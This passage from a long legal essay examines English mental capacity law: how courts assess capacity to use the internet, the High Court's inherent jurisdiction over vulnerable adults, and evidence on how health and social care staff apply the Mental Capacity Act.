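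The standard is lower than it may look. A person needs to know that privacy settings exist, but not how they work, and can have help in deciding whether to use them. Cobb chose the words "rude or offensive" because people with learning disabilities would easily understand them to cover pornography as well as abuse. The sixth item is meant to check that a person knows to avoid such material, and is not an accurate statement of the criminal law.

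Cobb considered adding to the list that internet use can harm the user psychologically. He accepted that it can be addictive, and that extreme pornography, violent sites or radicalising material can distort someone's view of relationships. But he left this out because many people with capacity never think about the risk or are indifferent to it, and it would be unfair to require more foresight from A than from them. The omission is still striking in A's case, since his social worker thought that a compulsion to communicate online overrode his concern for his own safety. An assessor can take such a compulsion into account under "use or weigh" if it stops the person from using the six facts on the list.

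The same reasoning might have justified removing other items too. Many people with capacity never change their privacy settings, and some post things in order to offend.

Cobb found that neither A nor B had capacity. People had already tried and failed to teach A about the risks, so the finding about him was final. Cobb approved a plan that let A use one of his care provider's iPads for a limited time each day, under some supervision. His own phone could not go online, and he agreed that staff could check its messages daily. B had not yet had enough help, so the finding about her was temporary while professionals tried to teach her.

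### The contradiction over Mr C

Cobb also found that B could decide where to live, although she could not decide about care, contact or sexual relations. So she could choose to move in with Mr C but not to see him. Garden Court Chambers' *Social Welfare Update* (2019) reports that the court had forbidden Mr C to contact her and gave him a suspended sentence of 28 days for disobeying. Cobb had noticed "some artificiality around the results", but thought the law required them.

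The Court of Appeal disagreed in *B v A Local Authority* in June 2019. It held that Cobb had analysed B's decisions as "self-contained silos" and overlooked how they overlapped. Before B could choose to live with Mr C, she had to be able to understand and weigh the foreseeable consequences, which would include contact with him, sex with him and whatever care he provided.

In PC's case, the same court had drawn the opposite conclusion from a mismatch between two findings, doubting that a woman who had capacity to decide to marry a man lacked capacity to decide to live with him. A mismatch suggests that one finding is wrong, but the evidence has to show which one, and in B's case it pointed towards incapacity. According to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *B v A Local Authority* (2019), Cobb had found that B did not understand Mr C's convictions or know how to tell good people from bad online.

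The Official Solicitor, who represented B, had appealed over sexual relations and social media. The court dismissed the appeal on sexual relations, holding that B needed to be able to understand how infections spread through sex and that condoms reduce the risk. On social media, Doughty Street Chambers' *Internet use, sexual relations and residence* reports an objection to items 3 and 6 of Cobb's list. There was technically nothing to appeal, because the Official Solicitor accepted that B lacked capacity and disputed only the reasoning. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Sex, social media and 'silos'* quotes the judges' view that any such list is "no more than guidance to be adapted to the facts".

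This flexibility is useful because Cobb wrote his list for two people whose main problems were sexual. The list covers online fraud only as one kind of exploitation. It does not mention gambling sites, where people can lose their savings without being deceived, or chatbots, which may give wrong advice without anyone intending harm. An assessor can add such risks when they are relevant to the person, as long as people with capacity would normally consider them.

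An assessor can heed the warning about silos and still follow Cobb's separation of internet use from contact by asking separate questions but using the same evidence wherever it is relevant. If B cannot see that Mr C is dangerous when she visits him, she is unlikely to see it on WhatsApp. But a woman who cannot organise her own care may still understand that strangers can lie to her.

Decisions about internet use and contact overlapped in *Re EOA*, a case heard by Mr Justice Williams. EOA was 19 and autistic, and his parents had isolated him from society and indoctrinated him with extreme religious and anti-social beliefs. According to Williams (2021), he did not yet understand how people deceive and exploit others online. A psychiatrist thought he could learn this fairly easily, partly because his conspiratorial views required a similar level of thought. EOA also wanted to use the internet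 to find and be reunited with his parents and a brother who still held the beliefs, but his rigid thinking stopped him from weighing the risk they posed. Williams treated this as a decision about contact and the internet as only one way he might contact them.

### What people say and what they do online

*TW v Middlesbrough Council* (Gollop, 2023) concerned Tony, a man in his fifties who was profoundly deaf, had cerebral palsy and had a long history of viewing images of child sexual abuse. He had learned what to say about the sixth item on Cobb's list, and could say that viewing the images was wrong when someone asked him directly. He also knew that people would be cross and take the internet away, so he hid devices when he could. But Gollop reports a psychologist's evidence that Tony did not know what words like "court" and "prison" meant in reality, or how the images harmed children. He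 kept viewing them after completing internet safety training.

The psychologist, who was fluent in sign language, found that Tony's IQ was too high for a diagnosis of learning disability. She traced his difficulties to a childhood in schools for hearing children, where he had little effective communication with anyone his own age. By the end of the hearing everyone agreed that he lacked capacity, and Gollop accepted this without requiring a formal diagnosis. The finding is plausible, but it depends heavily on the psychologist's skill in looking beyond his answers, and a man who hides a forbidden device may understand the rules very well.

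In *Re AA* (Keehan, 2021), by contrast, the judge decided that AA had capacity to use the internet and social media. AA was 20 and autistic, and had an attachment disorder that gave him a powerful need to form relationships. For some months in 2021 he had an online relationship with a man and sent him a naked photograph. When the man asked for more explicit material, AA ended the relationship and blocked him. A psychiatrist thought that AA still lacked capacity because he could not apply what he learned about one risk to another. The judge respected this opinion but disagreed with it. AA had gone many months without apparently putting himself at risk online. He was also learning to drive and looking for a job, and his social worker said he had "blossomed" since August, when staff relaxed some of their restrictions on him.

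Keehan's judgment relies on AA's recent conduct rather than going through Cobb's list. That conduct is indirect evidence, since someone can stay safe for months because nobody has tried to deceive him. But the council had to prove incapacity, and the fact that AA had blocked MJ was good evidence that he could act on a risk once he saw it. Keehan also stopped the daily checks of AA's devices. The checks upset AA and revealed very little because of settings he had put on the devices.

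### Would other users pass?

C was 28 and had a moderate intellectual disability. In 2017 graphic sexual images, some of them extreme, were found on her devices, and she spent a long time on bail before the police dropped the case. When the Court of Protection considered her internet use in 2020, her barrister argued that Cobb's test could easily become too strict, since many people without a severe disability use the internet casually, take risks and reason poorly about them without having their phones taken away.

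Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental capacity, the internet, and when is it better to be honest* reports that Judge Mark Rogers found the barrister's argument attractive but rejected it. He thought Cobb's list was practical and that C's assessor had not applied it too academically, and he found that C lacked capacity. His reasoning does not fully answer the barrister's argument, because many ordinary users could still fail a test based on a simple list.

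A better answer is the Court of Appeal's remark, about sexual relations, that an assessment is "not a general knowledge test". A user who has never heard of location settings can pass if he understands them once somebody explains them, as most casual users probably would. This answer works less well for the requirement to "use or weigh" information. Many people know that a photograph can spread but send it without thinking, and an observer may find it hard to tell them apart from C. Mental Capacity Law and Policy points out that choosing the relevant information always involves deciding what people *should* think about.

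Rogers also limited how much support can count towards capacity. C would have needed someone beside her whenever she went online, prompting her so often that the choices would no longer be her own. He called this "a fiction rather than a genuine exercise in autonomy". That description is fair, but the limit also means that a person who could use the internet safely with constant help will count as lacking capacity, and other people will decide how much she can use it.

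### Who decides, and about how much?

XY, a man of 29 with autism, obsessive-compulsive disorder and several other conditions, had posted racist comments and given strangers his full name and address. Professionals had repeatedly found that he lacked capacity to decide about his internet use. In 2024 a social worker listed risks including scams, meeting the wrong people, poor sleep and the amount of time he spent on his device. Cobb's list covers the first two but not the last two, which are also problems for many people with capacity.

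In *Re XY*, Hilder (2026) held that XY's deputies needed express authority to make decisions about his internet use. All the parties accepted that XY lacked capacity, but they disagreed about who should decide for him. A court had appointed his parents and brothers as deputies, with authority over his "leisure or social activities". They thought this included the internet, which is a natural reading, since he spent much of his leisure time there. Hilder followed *Re A* in treating internet use as a separate kind of decision. She had already approved a plan to regulate his use while the case continued.

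Hilder's ruling shows a practical advantage of the separate test, because anyone who wants to control a person's internet use must make a case for that specifically. Doughty Street Chambers' *Capacity to tweet* welcomed *Re A* because assessors would no longer have to fit internet use into an assessment of care or contact. Under the Act, social workers can stop someone using social media only if the person lacks capacity and the restriction is in their best interests. Tayler rejected a headline in The Times saying that social workers could stop vulnerable people using it. Carers can also use the list to decide what to teach, which gives someone like B a chance to regain control.

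The test's main weakness is that it covers the whole internet at once. A man who cannot judge strangers' motives may still be able to watch football clips, message his sister and book a doctor's appointment, but under *Re A* he lacks capacity for all of it. Carers can restore the safer uses in a best interests plan, as A's did to some extent, but he then needs permission for them. Williams separated one use from the rest when the facts required it, and it would often be fairer to assess contact with strangers separately. This would mean more assessments, which Cobb wanted to avoid, but carers can already block one app on a phone without blocking the others.

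A plan that seems moderate can also lead someone to give up the internet altogether. Tony's carers offered him a computer on condition that somebody supervised his use of it, and he said he would rather not use one at all.

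## What can be done for an adult who has capacity but is at risk?

The Act gives nobody power over an adult who has capacity, however much danger that adult is in. Mr Dunn could give sensible answers to all his solicitor's questions while Colin lied to him about the van. A woman may know exactly what her husband will do to her and go back because he has threatened her sister. A man may live among rotting food with an untreated ulcer on his leg, understand the likely result, and turn every visitor away. All three could pass each part of the test. The Act also doesn't cover someone who fails the test only because another person controls them. Judge Rogers thought this applied to JW, because he attributed any inability she had to her husband.

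The High Court can sometimes help these adults under its inherent jurisdiction, a protective power that comes from judges' decisions rather than statute.

### SA's marriage

Lawyers still start from *Re SA*, a case that reached the High Court in December 2005, after Parliament had passed the Act but before it came into force. SA had just turned 18. She was profoundly deaf and communicated in British Sign Language, which neither of her parents could use. A psychologist found that she understood what marriage and sex involve, so she had capacity to marry. She was happy for her parents to find her a husband, probably from Pakistan, as long as she agreed to him, he spoke English and he came to live in her home city. Her council feared that her family would take her to Pakistan and marry her to a stranger against her wishes. Despite repeated explanations, she could not understand that the immigration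 authorities might keep a husband out of Britain.

Munby (2005), in *A Local Authority v MA & Ors*, held that the court could protect a woman even though she had capacity. The power covers vulnerable adults who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to make a free choice or give real consent. His examples of other reasons include deception, pain, tiredness and depression. If the court reasonably believes that someone is in this position, it can also act while it finds out whether they are.

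On undue influence, Munby drew on *Re T*, the blood transfusion case. He added that very little pressure may be enough when a parent or another dominating relative appeals to affection, duty or religion. He declined to define "vulnerable adult", and suspected that in theory there were few if any limits on the orders a judge could make.

The order Munby made was modest. Any arrangements for SA to marry had to be explained to her in sign language, so that she would understand who the man was and what the marriage would mean before she agreed to it. He said that protecting her was a means to the more important end of letting her exercise her right to self-determination. The main justification for the power is still that the court is trying to restore a person's free choice after someone or something has taken it away. That justification fits SA's case very well, since her own solicitor supported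 the order and even her mother told the judge that she "had no problem with it", but it is harder to apply to people who oppose the order.

In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), an elderly couple lived with their son in a house that one of them owned, and the council was worried about how he treated them. According to New Law Journal's *High Court—Inherent Jurisdiction—Vulnerable adults* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that the High Court keeps its power over vulnerable adults in cases the Act does not cover. Lord Donaldson had described the common law, in the sterilisation case *Re F*, as "the great safety net which lies behind all statute law". The Court of Appeal rejected a respectable argument that Parliament, by passing the Act, had settled which adults the courts could protect from their own decisions and had left everyone else free. Parliament had not provided in the Act for people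 whom somebody else prevents from deciding, and had not abolished the older power that protected them.

Nathalie Lieven was the son's barrister in *DL* and lost the case. Seven years later, as a judge, she had to decide how far the power extended.

### A flight from Heathrow

On the evening of 22 October 2026, a woman in her late twenties was due to fly from Heathrow to the Middle East to stay with her parents. Hours before the flight, Devon and Cornwall Police telephoned the out-of-hours judge, Mr Justice Hayden, and asked him to stop her leaving.

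The barrister Oliver Lewis describes her case in *Autonomy “squashed by coercion”*, a case note on the website Coercive control and the law. X, as the court called her, had lived in Europe with her husband and their young son. She said that her husband controlled her money, monitored her messages, and had beaten, strangled and raped her. No court has tested these allegations. In September she fled to England, took advice about divorce and claimed asylum. Early in October the police learned that her husband had allegedly got into her iCloud account, found her address and passed it to her family. She was then threatened with violence and death if she did not return to the marriage. Someone reported that her husband and her father had discussed coming to Britain to kill her for dishonouring the family. X rated her own chance of serious injury at "10 out of 10". The police took DNA samples from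 her so that they could identify her body if she was killed, and the detective noticed that she seemed flat and detached.

After renewed contact with her husband, X changed her mind completely and wanted to reconcile with him and see her son. She told the police that she was travelling of her own free will and trusted her family to protect her, although she had earlier described her father as an immediate danger. She also said, "I have to go."

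The police did not claim that X lacked capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Protecting autonomy* (2026) reports that they accepted she could understand, retain and communicate the information relevant to her decision. Hayden's summary of their position does not mention whether she could weigh that information, which may have been the difficulty, but he describes her capacity as clear. The police argued that coercion had "squashed" her ability to act on her own wishes. They asked for a temporary order banning her from leaving England and Wales and restricting her passport and travel. Detective Sergeant Portch, who planned to meet her at the airport, wanted to give her "some breathing space". The order would not make her divorce her husband, live anywhere in particular or accept any help.

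Hayden made the order, and the police took X's passport. At a second hearing a week later, X had a lawyer. Portch reported that X had engaged well with the police and support agencies, and now accepted that the journey would probably have ended in her death. Hayden thought so too. Her son was still with her husband and remained a reason for her to go back, so officers were looking into ways of checking on the boy through Interpol.

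Hayden relied on the contrast between X's new position and her earlier accounts of abuse, which were detailed and consistent and which she had never withdrawn. He said that the aim had been "to restore, rather than to restrict" her ability to choose, and that deferring to an "overborne and distorted" decision while ignoring the danger to her life would have meant abandoning her.

This order is hard to object to. X would probably have died if the police were right and the judge had refused, whereas she lost only a flight and some weeks of travel if they were wrong. The argument from two kinds of error is most persuasive here because the intervention was brief and she could still go later. The judge could also compare X's new account with her earlier one, so he did not need to rely on his view of her marriage.

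But people do go back to partners they have accused, so a change of mind does not prove coercion. A judge who treats the first statement as the genuine one has to explain why. In X's case, the threats and tracking happened between her two statements, which is a good reason to do so. Her later agreement with the order also supports this, though it came only a week afterwards and the evidence for it came mostly from the officer who had asked for the order.

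A council failed to get a similar ban in 2022. Mental Health Law Online's *London Borough of Islington v EF* describes EF, a young woman with schizoaffective disorder who wanted to join her partner in Brazil. He was 11 years older, had met her online when she was 14 and sent her an engagement ring when she was 15. The judge accepted that EF was vulnerable and under undue influence, but found that she was still able to make the decision, which was "very unwise". To justify a ban, influence must be strong enough to stop the person choosing, and no judge has said how to measure that.

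### Mr Meyers and his son

Mr Meyers, who was 97, blind and physically disabled, wanted to go on living with his son in his own bungalow, in what 39 Essex Chambers' *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* calls "deeply squalid conditions". The council asked the High Court to declare that it had met its duties to him. Hayden heard this case too, in February 2019. According to Garden Court Chambers' *Southend-on-Sea Borough Council v Mr Meyers* (2019), he found that Mr Meyers had capacity but was a vulnerable adult whose life would be at risk if he kept sharing a home with his son.

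Hayden admired Mr Meyers's "eloquent assertion of his right to take his own decisions", and wrote that he instinctively recoiled from overriding an adult with capacity. But in a passage quoted by 39 Essex Chambers, he called the son's influence "malign in its effect if not in its intention" and said it left Mr Meyers unable to make a truly informed decision about his own survival. He therefore ruled that the two men could not live together. His ideal solution was for Mr Meyers to return to the bungalow with carers and without his son. Mental Health Law Online notes press reports from the following month that Mr Meyers had gone home and told the judge he was "living again".

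That ending is happier than most critics would have predicted, but the reasoning still worries me more than the reasoning in X's case. X changed her mind once the pressure eased, whereas Mr Meyers had told the court plainly that he wanted both the bungalow and his son. A father's attachment to a difficult son may be undue influence or just love, and if very little pressure can suffice, as Munby remarked, it is almost impossible for the father to show which. At 97, he also had little time to lose to delay. If the purpose is to restore a free choice, the court ought at some point to ask him again and accept his answer.

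Before the final hearing, an interim order had gone further and deprived Mr Meyers of his liberty. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state can detain someone on mental health grounds only if they are of unsound mind. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, reasoning that there was some evidence that Mr Meyers was of unsound mind and that in an emergency the court could act before establishing it. Pugh argues in *Emergencies and Equivocality Under the Inherent Jurisdiction* (2019) that the decision was flawed. She has a strong point, since someone who has not been shown to lack capacity should not need to win an appeal to regain his liberty.

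### Can the court tell someone where to live?

Lieven took a narrower view that September. KR was 59 and seriously disabled by a brain injury in 2004. Croydon council wanted an injunction to stop him living with his wife. After two of its social workers gave evidence on the first day, the council's barrister accepted that the case could not continue, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge rejects application by council under inherent jurisdiction*.

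Lieven gave a full judgment anyway. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Judgment of Lieven J emphasises proper limits of the inherent jurisdiction* (2019), she held that physical disability and complicated family relationships do not by themselves justify using the power. She also held that the Act's rule against assumptions based on age or condition applies just as strongly here. She distinguished *Meyers* as "a truly exceptional case", in which the council had tried everything else, including controlling the son.

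Earlier the same month, in *Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council v PR and Others*, Mr Justice Cobb had examined whether a court could or should make such orders against the adult it was protecting. An order against the other person is usually easier to defend. In a 2024 case, the court was protecting a woman who had capacity to decide where to live and whom to see. It banned her abusive husband from removing her from her care home and from having direct contact with her unless a third party supported it, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Wakefield Metropolitan District Council v FH* (2025). The order was against him, but it also meant that she could not see him alone, even if she wanted to, so the practical difference between the two kinds of order is smaller than the legal one.

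The deeper objection is that judges are overruling people whom Parliament left free to decide for themselves. A council that cannot satisfy the Act's safeguards can ask the High Court to use a power with no statutory limits and no agreed definition of who is vulnerable. Lewis, in *Coercive control dressed up as care*, observes that judges have been reluctant to say how to measure vulnerability. He also dislikes the word because it directs attention to the victim, when the cause of abuse is the abuser's decision to commit it.

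Defenders can answer that the Act protects a person's own decisions, and that someone acting under threat of death is carrying out another person's decision. That answer works for coercion and fraud, but not for the wider part of Munby's description, which extends to "weakness (physical, mental or moral)", because almost any unwise decision involves one of those. Cooper, a lawyer who acted for a council in a case before Cobb, describes a man whom nobody was oppressing. He had physical and mental health problems and chronically abused alcohol, and the council wanted authority to provide care, although his last assessment had found that he had capacity. If he was too ill or too drunk to decide, it would have been better to find out whether he still had capacity under the Act. If he was able to decide, the court would not seem to have been freeing him from anyone's control.

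The power looks secure for now. Lady Hale, a former president of the Supreme Court, and the barrister Rob George have challenged the basis on which the High Court grants such orders for children, but the Supreme Court did not take up their challenge in a 2026 adoption case. 39 Essex Chambers infers in its *Mental Capacity Report May 2026 Childrens Capacity* (2026) that, for vulnerable adults too, there is now less question about whether the power exists than about how it is used.

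### Help without a High Court order

In *The great safety net*, Brindle, Jawaid and Kennedy advise clinicians to treat the inherent jurisdiction as a last resort and to consider the statutory alternatives. In England the main one is section 42 of the Care Act 2014. It requires a council to make enquiries when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult with care needs is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Neglect can include self-neglect. The duty applies whether or not the adult has capacity. The enquiry may be a phone call or a long investigation, and it ends with a decision about what to do and who should do it. The council cannot impose that decision on an adult who has capacity and declines it.

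In Mr Dunn's case, a social worker could see him without Colin, tell him what she had found out about the removals business, and help him talk to his bank. She could also report a suspected fraud to the police. He would still be free to lend the money.

The person doing the harm may be prosecuted. In 2015 England and Wales became the first jurisdiction to make coercive and controlling behaviour a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. In a 2021 family case quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Coercive and controlling behaviour*, Hayden explained that coercion usually involves a pattern of acts such as assault, humiliation and threats, while controlling behaviour makes someone subordinate and wears away their sense of autonomy. The offence covers partners and family members, so it would not apply to Colin, who is only a friend.

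Lewis reports that courts convicted 853 people of the offence in the year to March 2025, 832 of them men. Prosecutors can therefore prove the offence, but the figures don't measure how many victims were safer afterwards. The offence is difficult to prove because trauma damages memory. When a psychiatrist asked one woman about her daughter throwing food over her, she said it was so traumatic she could not remember what had happened. Other victims repeat what the abuser has coached them to say, even when the abuser is out of the room.

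Repeated visits can build trust with an adult at risk. Lewis advises lawyers to send the same person each time, since a client will not trust a stranger after one meeting and may feel abandoned if the visitor keeps changing. Social workers have the same problem with a frightened wife or a man who hoards. A visitor who returns every week with a small offer, such as a lift to the clinic, may eventually learn something that a formal assessment would not have revealed.

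All of this depends on getting into the adult's home, and an abuser may refuse entry. The law on entry differs across Britain. Wales has powers under the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014, and Scotland has them under the Adult Support and Protection (Scotland) Act 2007.

| | Getting in | What officials can do next |
|---|---|---|
| England | Social workers have no special power of entry for a section 42 enquiry. Police can enter by force to save life or limb. | Continue the enquiry and offer help, or apply to the High Court. |
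| Wales | A magistrate can authorise an officer to enter. | Speak to the adult in private and find out whether they are deciding freely, but not remove them. |
| Scotland | Council officers can visit to make inquiries, and a sheriff, a local judge, can grant a warrant if necessary. | With a sheriff's order, take the adult away for assessment, move them for up to seven days, or ban someone else from a place for up to six months. |

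A Scottish sheriff can make a protection order for an adult who refuses consent only if the sheriff reasonably believes that someone has put undue pressure on the adult to refuse, and that no step the adult would agree to could protect them. This is close to what Hayden did for X, except that the Scottish Parliament wrote down the conditions and set time limits. That seems better than leaving judges to work out the limits of their power case by case, although a sheriff still has to distinguish pressure from affection.

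There is little good evidence on how well any of these powers work. English councils record whether a risk remained, fell or disappeared by the end of an enquiry, but they are judging their own work, and the record does not show what happened a year later. Comparing England with Scotland would not isolate the effect of a power of entry, because their care services also differ in many ways. Published court cases are a poor sample because urgent telephone applications like X's do not usually lead to a written judgment. Hayden wrote one in X's case partly to praise the police.

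A power of entry would only allow someone to talk to the man with the ulcer. If he has capacity and nobody is pressuring him to refuse, a Scottish sheriff could not order his removal without his consent, and a Welsh officer would have to leave once they had spoken. A nurse could still ask to change the dressing, and come back the following week if he says no.

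## How well is the Act applied in health and social care?

The man with the ulcer may refuse a dressing only if he has capacity, so it matters a great deal whether anyone checks. In March 2014, a House of Lords committee examining whether the Act was working as Parliament intended reported that staff often failed to assess capacity or assessed it badly. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The House of Lords Report 2*, the committee questioned 61 witnesses at 15 public hearings, received more than 200 written submissions, and met people with learning disabilities and people with dementia. Civil servants called the Act "a success" when the hearings began, but by the last hearing a minister was describing its implementation as a "work in progress".

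### Two opposite mistakes

The committee found that staff did not always presume capacity when they should, seldom helped people to decide, and obstructed decisions they thought unwise. Professionals in health care tended to be paternalistic, and those in social care tended to avoid risk. In a passage that Rescare reproduces, the committee said that for many of them the Act appeared to be "an optional add-on". Bartlett (2014), the committee's specialist adviser, writes in *Good Act, Poor Implementation* that assessments were usually prompted by a perceived risk or an unusual event, such as a resident becoming violent.

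Other staff used the presumption of capacity to excuse poor care or no care at all. The committee thought that some did so deliberately to avoid responsibility for a vulnerable adult. Bartlett adds that this was most evident when the person's supposed choice saved the care provider money.

Both mistakes come from not finding out how the person is deciding. The same care home could easily stop a capable resident from going out and let a confused resident refuse every wash, because staff skipped that conversation with each of them. The problem is hard to correct with a slogan, since telling staff to respect choices may lead them to abandon more people, and telling them to be careful may lead them to overrule more.

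The committee could not say how common either mistake was. People who write to a parliamentary inquiry often have a grievance or a professional interest, and hardly anyone sent evidence about banks or the police. The government had no figures either. It had once listed ways to judge the Act's success, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them, and called this "indefensible".

### What hospital records show

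The best numbers come from *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* (2013). Brown, Tulloch and colleagues searched the electronic notes for all 17,744 admissions of people aged 16 or over to the psychiatric wards of one large London trust between May 2006 and January 2010. Two of them then read every entry containing the word "capacity" to see whether it recorded an assessment.

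Staff had recorded a capacity assessment in 1,732 admissions, or 9.8 per cent. The share rose from 5 per cent in the first month to over 17 per cent in the last, with no sudden jump when the Act came into force in 2007. In another 423 admissions, somebody suggested an assessment but nobody recorded doing one. Even among patients detained for more than three months, whose doctors must certify whether they can consent to continued medication, fewer than a quarter had a recorded assessment.

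The law does not require staff to test everyone, so a low figure is not in itself a failure. But earlier research in the same trust found that about a quarter of psychiatric inpatients were informal patients (not detained) who could not make decisions about treatment. If that share applied here, there would have been about 4,400 such admissions. Staff recorded an assessment for only 433 informal admissions of any kind.

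Only 254 of the 1,732 recorded assessments, or 14.7 per cent, explicitly used the Act's criteria. Most gave no criteria or arbitrary ones. The share using the Act's criteria was 11.5 per cent before the Act came into force and 15.5 per cent afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These figures probably make practice look worse than it was. The search missed scanned handwritten forms and any assessment that did not use the word "capacity". A doctor may also assess a patient well but write down only the result, although a patient who wants to challenge a finding needs to know the reasons for it.

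The records are also old and cover one trust. Good figures on recent assessments are scarce. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental capacity myths* (2025) includes a call for research on how far the Act has become part of ordinary practice and whether training and assessment tools work. It also quotes the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, as saying that the Act directly affects millions of people.

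### Inquiries after a death

The local safeguarding board holds a safeguarding adult review when an adult with care needs dies or suffers serious harm and there is concern about how agencies worked together. The magazine Community Care reports that in an analysis of 27 London reviews, mental capacity came up in 21 and was the subject on which agencies most often had lessons to learn.

The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews*, by Preston-Shoot, Braye and colleagues, covers 652 reviews completed in England between April 2019 and March 2023. The reviews concerned 861 people, of whom 82 per cent had died. Researchers studied 229 of the reviews in depth. They found criticism of how staff had dealt with capacity in 58 per cent of these, and praise for it in 11 per cent.

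The 58 per cent figure can't be read as the failure rate for ordinary assessments, because boards review only cases that went badly and the researchers deliberately included more of the rarer kinds of abuse. Reviewers also know how each case ended, and after a death they can easily see a refusal of help as a warning that staff should have recognised.

A review of three people found that professionals had assumed all three had capacity and seemed to have regarded their behaviour as lifestyle choices. Nobody explored the influence of alcohol or brain damage, or considered whether either had affected the three people's executive function. The professionals also didn't understand how coercion by others was affecting the three people's decisions.

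An assessment might still have found that all three could decide for themselves, but it would have given staff some idea of what to do next. Someone whose brain injury prevents them from weighing a risk needs others to decide in their best interests, while someone acting under threat may need the police or the High Court. The professionals called everything a choice, and so avoided finding out which kind of help each person needed.

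In other cases, staff doubted a person's capacity but did not follow this up. One review covered four adults. In three of the cases, somebody had questioned the person's capacity after an apparently unwise decision, but the reviewer found no evidence that anyone had then assessed it. Another reviewer attributed this kind of inaction to the familiar misreading of section 1(4) as a right to make unwise decisions.

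The opposite mistake appears in the same reviews. One agency said it had "deemed" a person to lack capacity and that a full test was unnecessary because the person was being taken to hospital. In other cases, doctors authorised hidden medication with no record of a capacity assessment, and professionals let parents decide for an adult whose capacity nobody had assessed.

Reviews are much better at uncovering neglect than interference, though, because boards don't hold inquiries when someone who could decide for herself spends her last two years in a nursing home she did not want. The reviews therefore cannot show which mistake is more common, and an agency that learned only from them would probably become too protective.

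### Why assessments go wrong

A proper assessment takes time. Luke's nurse had to come back after lunch, and Mr Dunn's solicitor had to visit again. Workload or staffing was a problem in 27 per cent of the 229 reviews. The University of Bristol's *Mental Capacity, Self-Neglect, and Adult Safeguarding Practices*, a 2020 study of six reviews, suggests that overworked staff may use capacity, consciously or not, as a way of "disposing" of cases. A finding of incapacity creates more work, because somebody then has to organise a decision in the person's best interests.

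Training was a problem in 23 per cent of the reviews, but more training may not help. In Hansard's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2015), a member of the Lords who had taught the Act to doctors complained that trainers made it "ever more complicated". The member said trainees came away with a patchy grasp of the principles and kept looking for boxes to tick because they were afraid of risk.

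Fear of blame can make staff overprotective or reluctant to intervene. A ward sister worried about a fall may keep a patient in hospital, while a social worker worried about acting unlawfully may leave a man alone. In one review, practitioners thought that imposing any care infringed people's rights.

Some agencies also think assessing mental capacity is somebody else's job. In one case, a money management service, a community safety team and a support agency all left it to adult social care, although the money management service said the lack of an assessment was hindering its work.

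Templates are a partial remedy. Brown and colleagues found a dedicated form in only eight cases, though their search would have missed handwritten ones. A form that asks about each of the four abilities would make it harder to leave any out, but a hurried assessor can fill it in by repeating the words of the Act, which makes the record look better than the assessment was.

Hardly anyone outside the team checks the result of a capacity assessment. The Court of Protection hears a tiny share of cases, and Bartlett notes that the regulator gathered systematic data only on the procedure for depriving people of their liberty. A mistaken finding of capacity is especially likely to go unnoticed, because a person who is allowed to do what they want has no reason to complain. The Court of Appeal's ruling in TDB's case should make it easier to challenge a council that never assessed someone, but somebody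 still has to bring the challenge.

Nobody can check a capacity assessment if there is no record of it. Swindon Safeguarding Partnership describes a man it calls Bernard, who had a broken femur, a kidney injury and a new long-term catheter. Professionals asked for an urgent reassessment of his needs and capacity before he left hospital, but he discharged himself in April 2025 before anyone could complete it. Someone reportedly assessed his capacity around that time but did not formally record the assessment.

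### Reform in late 2026

The Lords committee wanted a single independent body to oversee the Act and report to Parliament every year. There is still no such body, although the National Mental Capacity Forum publishes reports on how the law is working.

The committee also wanted Parliament to replace the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the procedure for authorising the confinement of people in hospitals and care homes who lack capacity to agree to it. The committee's chairman, Lord Hardie, said in UK Parliament's *The Mental Capacity Act is failing, says Lords* (2014) that tens of thousands of people appeared to be confined without the law's protection. Parliament passed a replacement, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019, but it has never come into force. Mondaq reports that ministers planned to introduce it in 2020, postponed it several times, and in 2023 delayed it until after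 the next election.

The delay has also held up the Code of Practice, because the government put its guidance on the new safeguards into the draft of the revised Code, as DHSC and the Ministry of Justice's *Changes to the MCA Code of Practice and implementation of the LPS* explains. The government has promised another consultation, which is meant to lead to a revised Code. In June 2026, BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies* still listed it as expected that year. Staff are still working from a Code written in 2007.

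In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Cheshire West* that a person who could not consent to their living arrangements was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. On 2 June 2026 seven of the court's judges unanimously overruled that decision in *AGNI*, a case brought by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland. Assessors must now consider many factors together, including the type and purpose of the restrictions, how normal the setting is and whether the person objects. According to government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), a person who lacks capacity under the Act can sometimes give valid consent to confinement. They must be aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding and be able to express acceptance of the arrangements.

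The government expects the number of authorisations to fall significantly. In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026), for example, a judge found that a closely supervised man of 25 was not deprived of his liberty, although he would never be free to leave any place where he could live safely. Such rulings spare many contented people a legal procedure they do not need. But an authorisation involves outside assessors, who examine the person's capacity among other things, so fewer authorisations will probably mean fewer outside checks.

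Judge Burrows, who decided that case, also considered what protection remains when he ruled on a case about twin sisters. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses the sisters' case. He rejected an argument that someone independent of the state must review the restrictions on them, and relied largely on the duties that the Act and the Care Act place on councils. Staff in the safeguarding reviews often neglected those duties.

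### Is the test or the practice at fault?

The committee thought the Act was good and its implementation poor, and much of the evidence supports that view. About 85 per cent of the assessments that Brown and colleagues found did not mention the Act's criteria, so vague criteria can hardly explain their failings. Cairns and colleagues' interviewers, who worked in the same trust, had also shown that close agreement is possible. Most of the failures in the safeguarding reviews concern clear duties, such as assessing a person when there is reason to doubt their capacity and recording the result.

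But the committee was not well placed to judge the test itself, because its job was to find out whether the Act worked as Parliament had intended, without revisiting what Parliament should have done. Witnesses praised the Act's principles, but this does not show that they agreed on what it means to weigh a risk.

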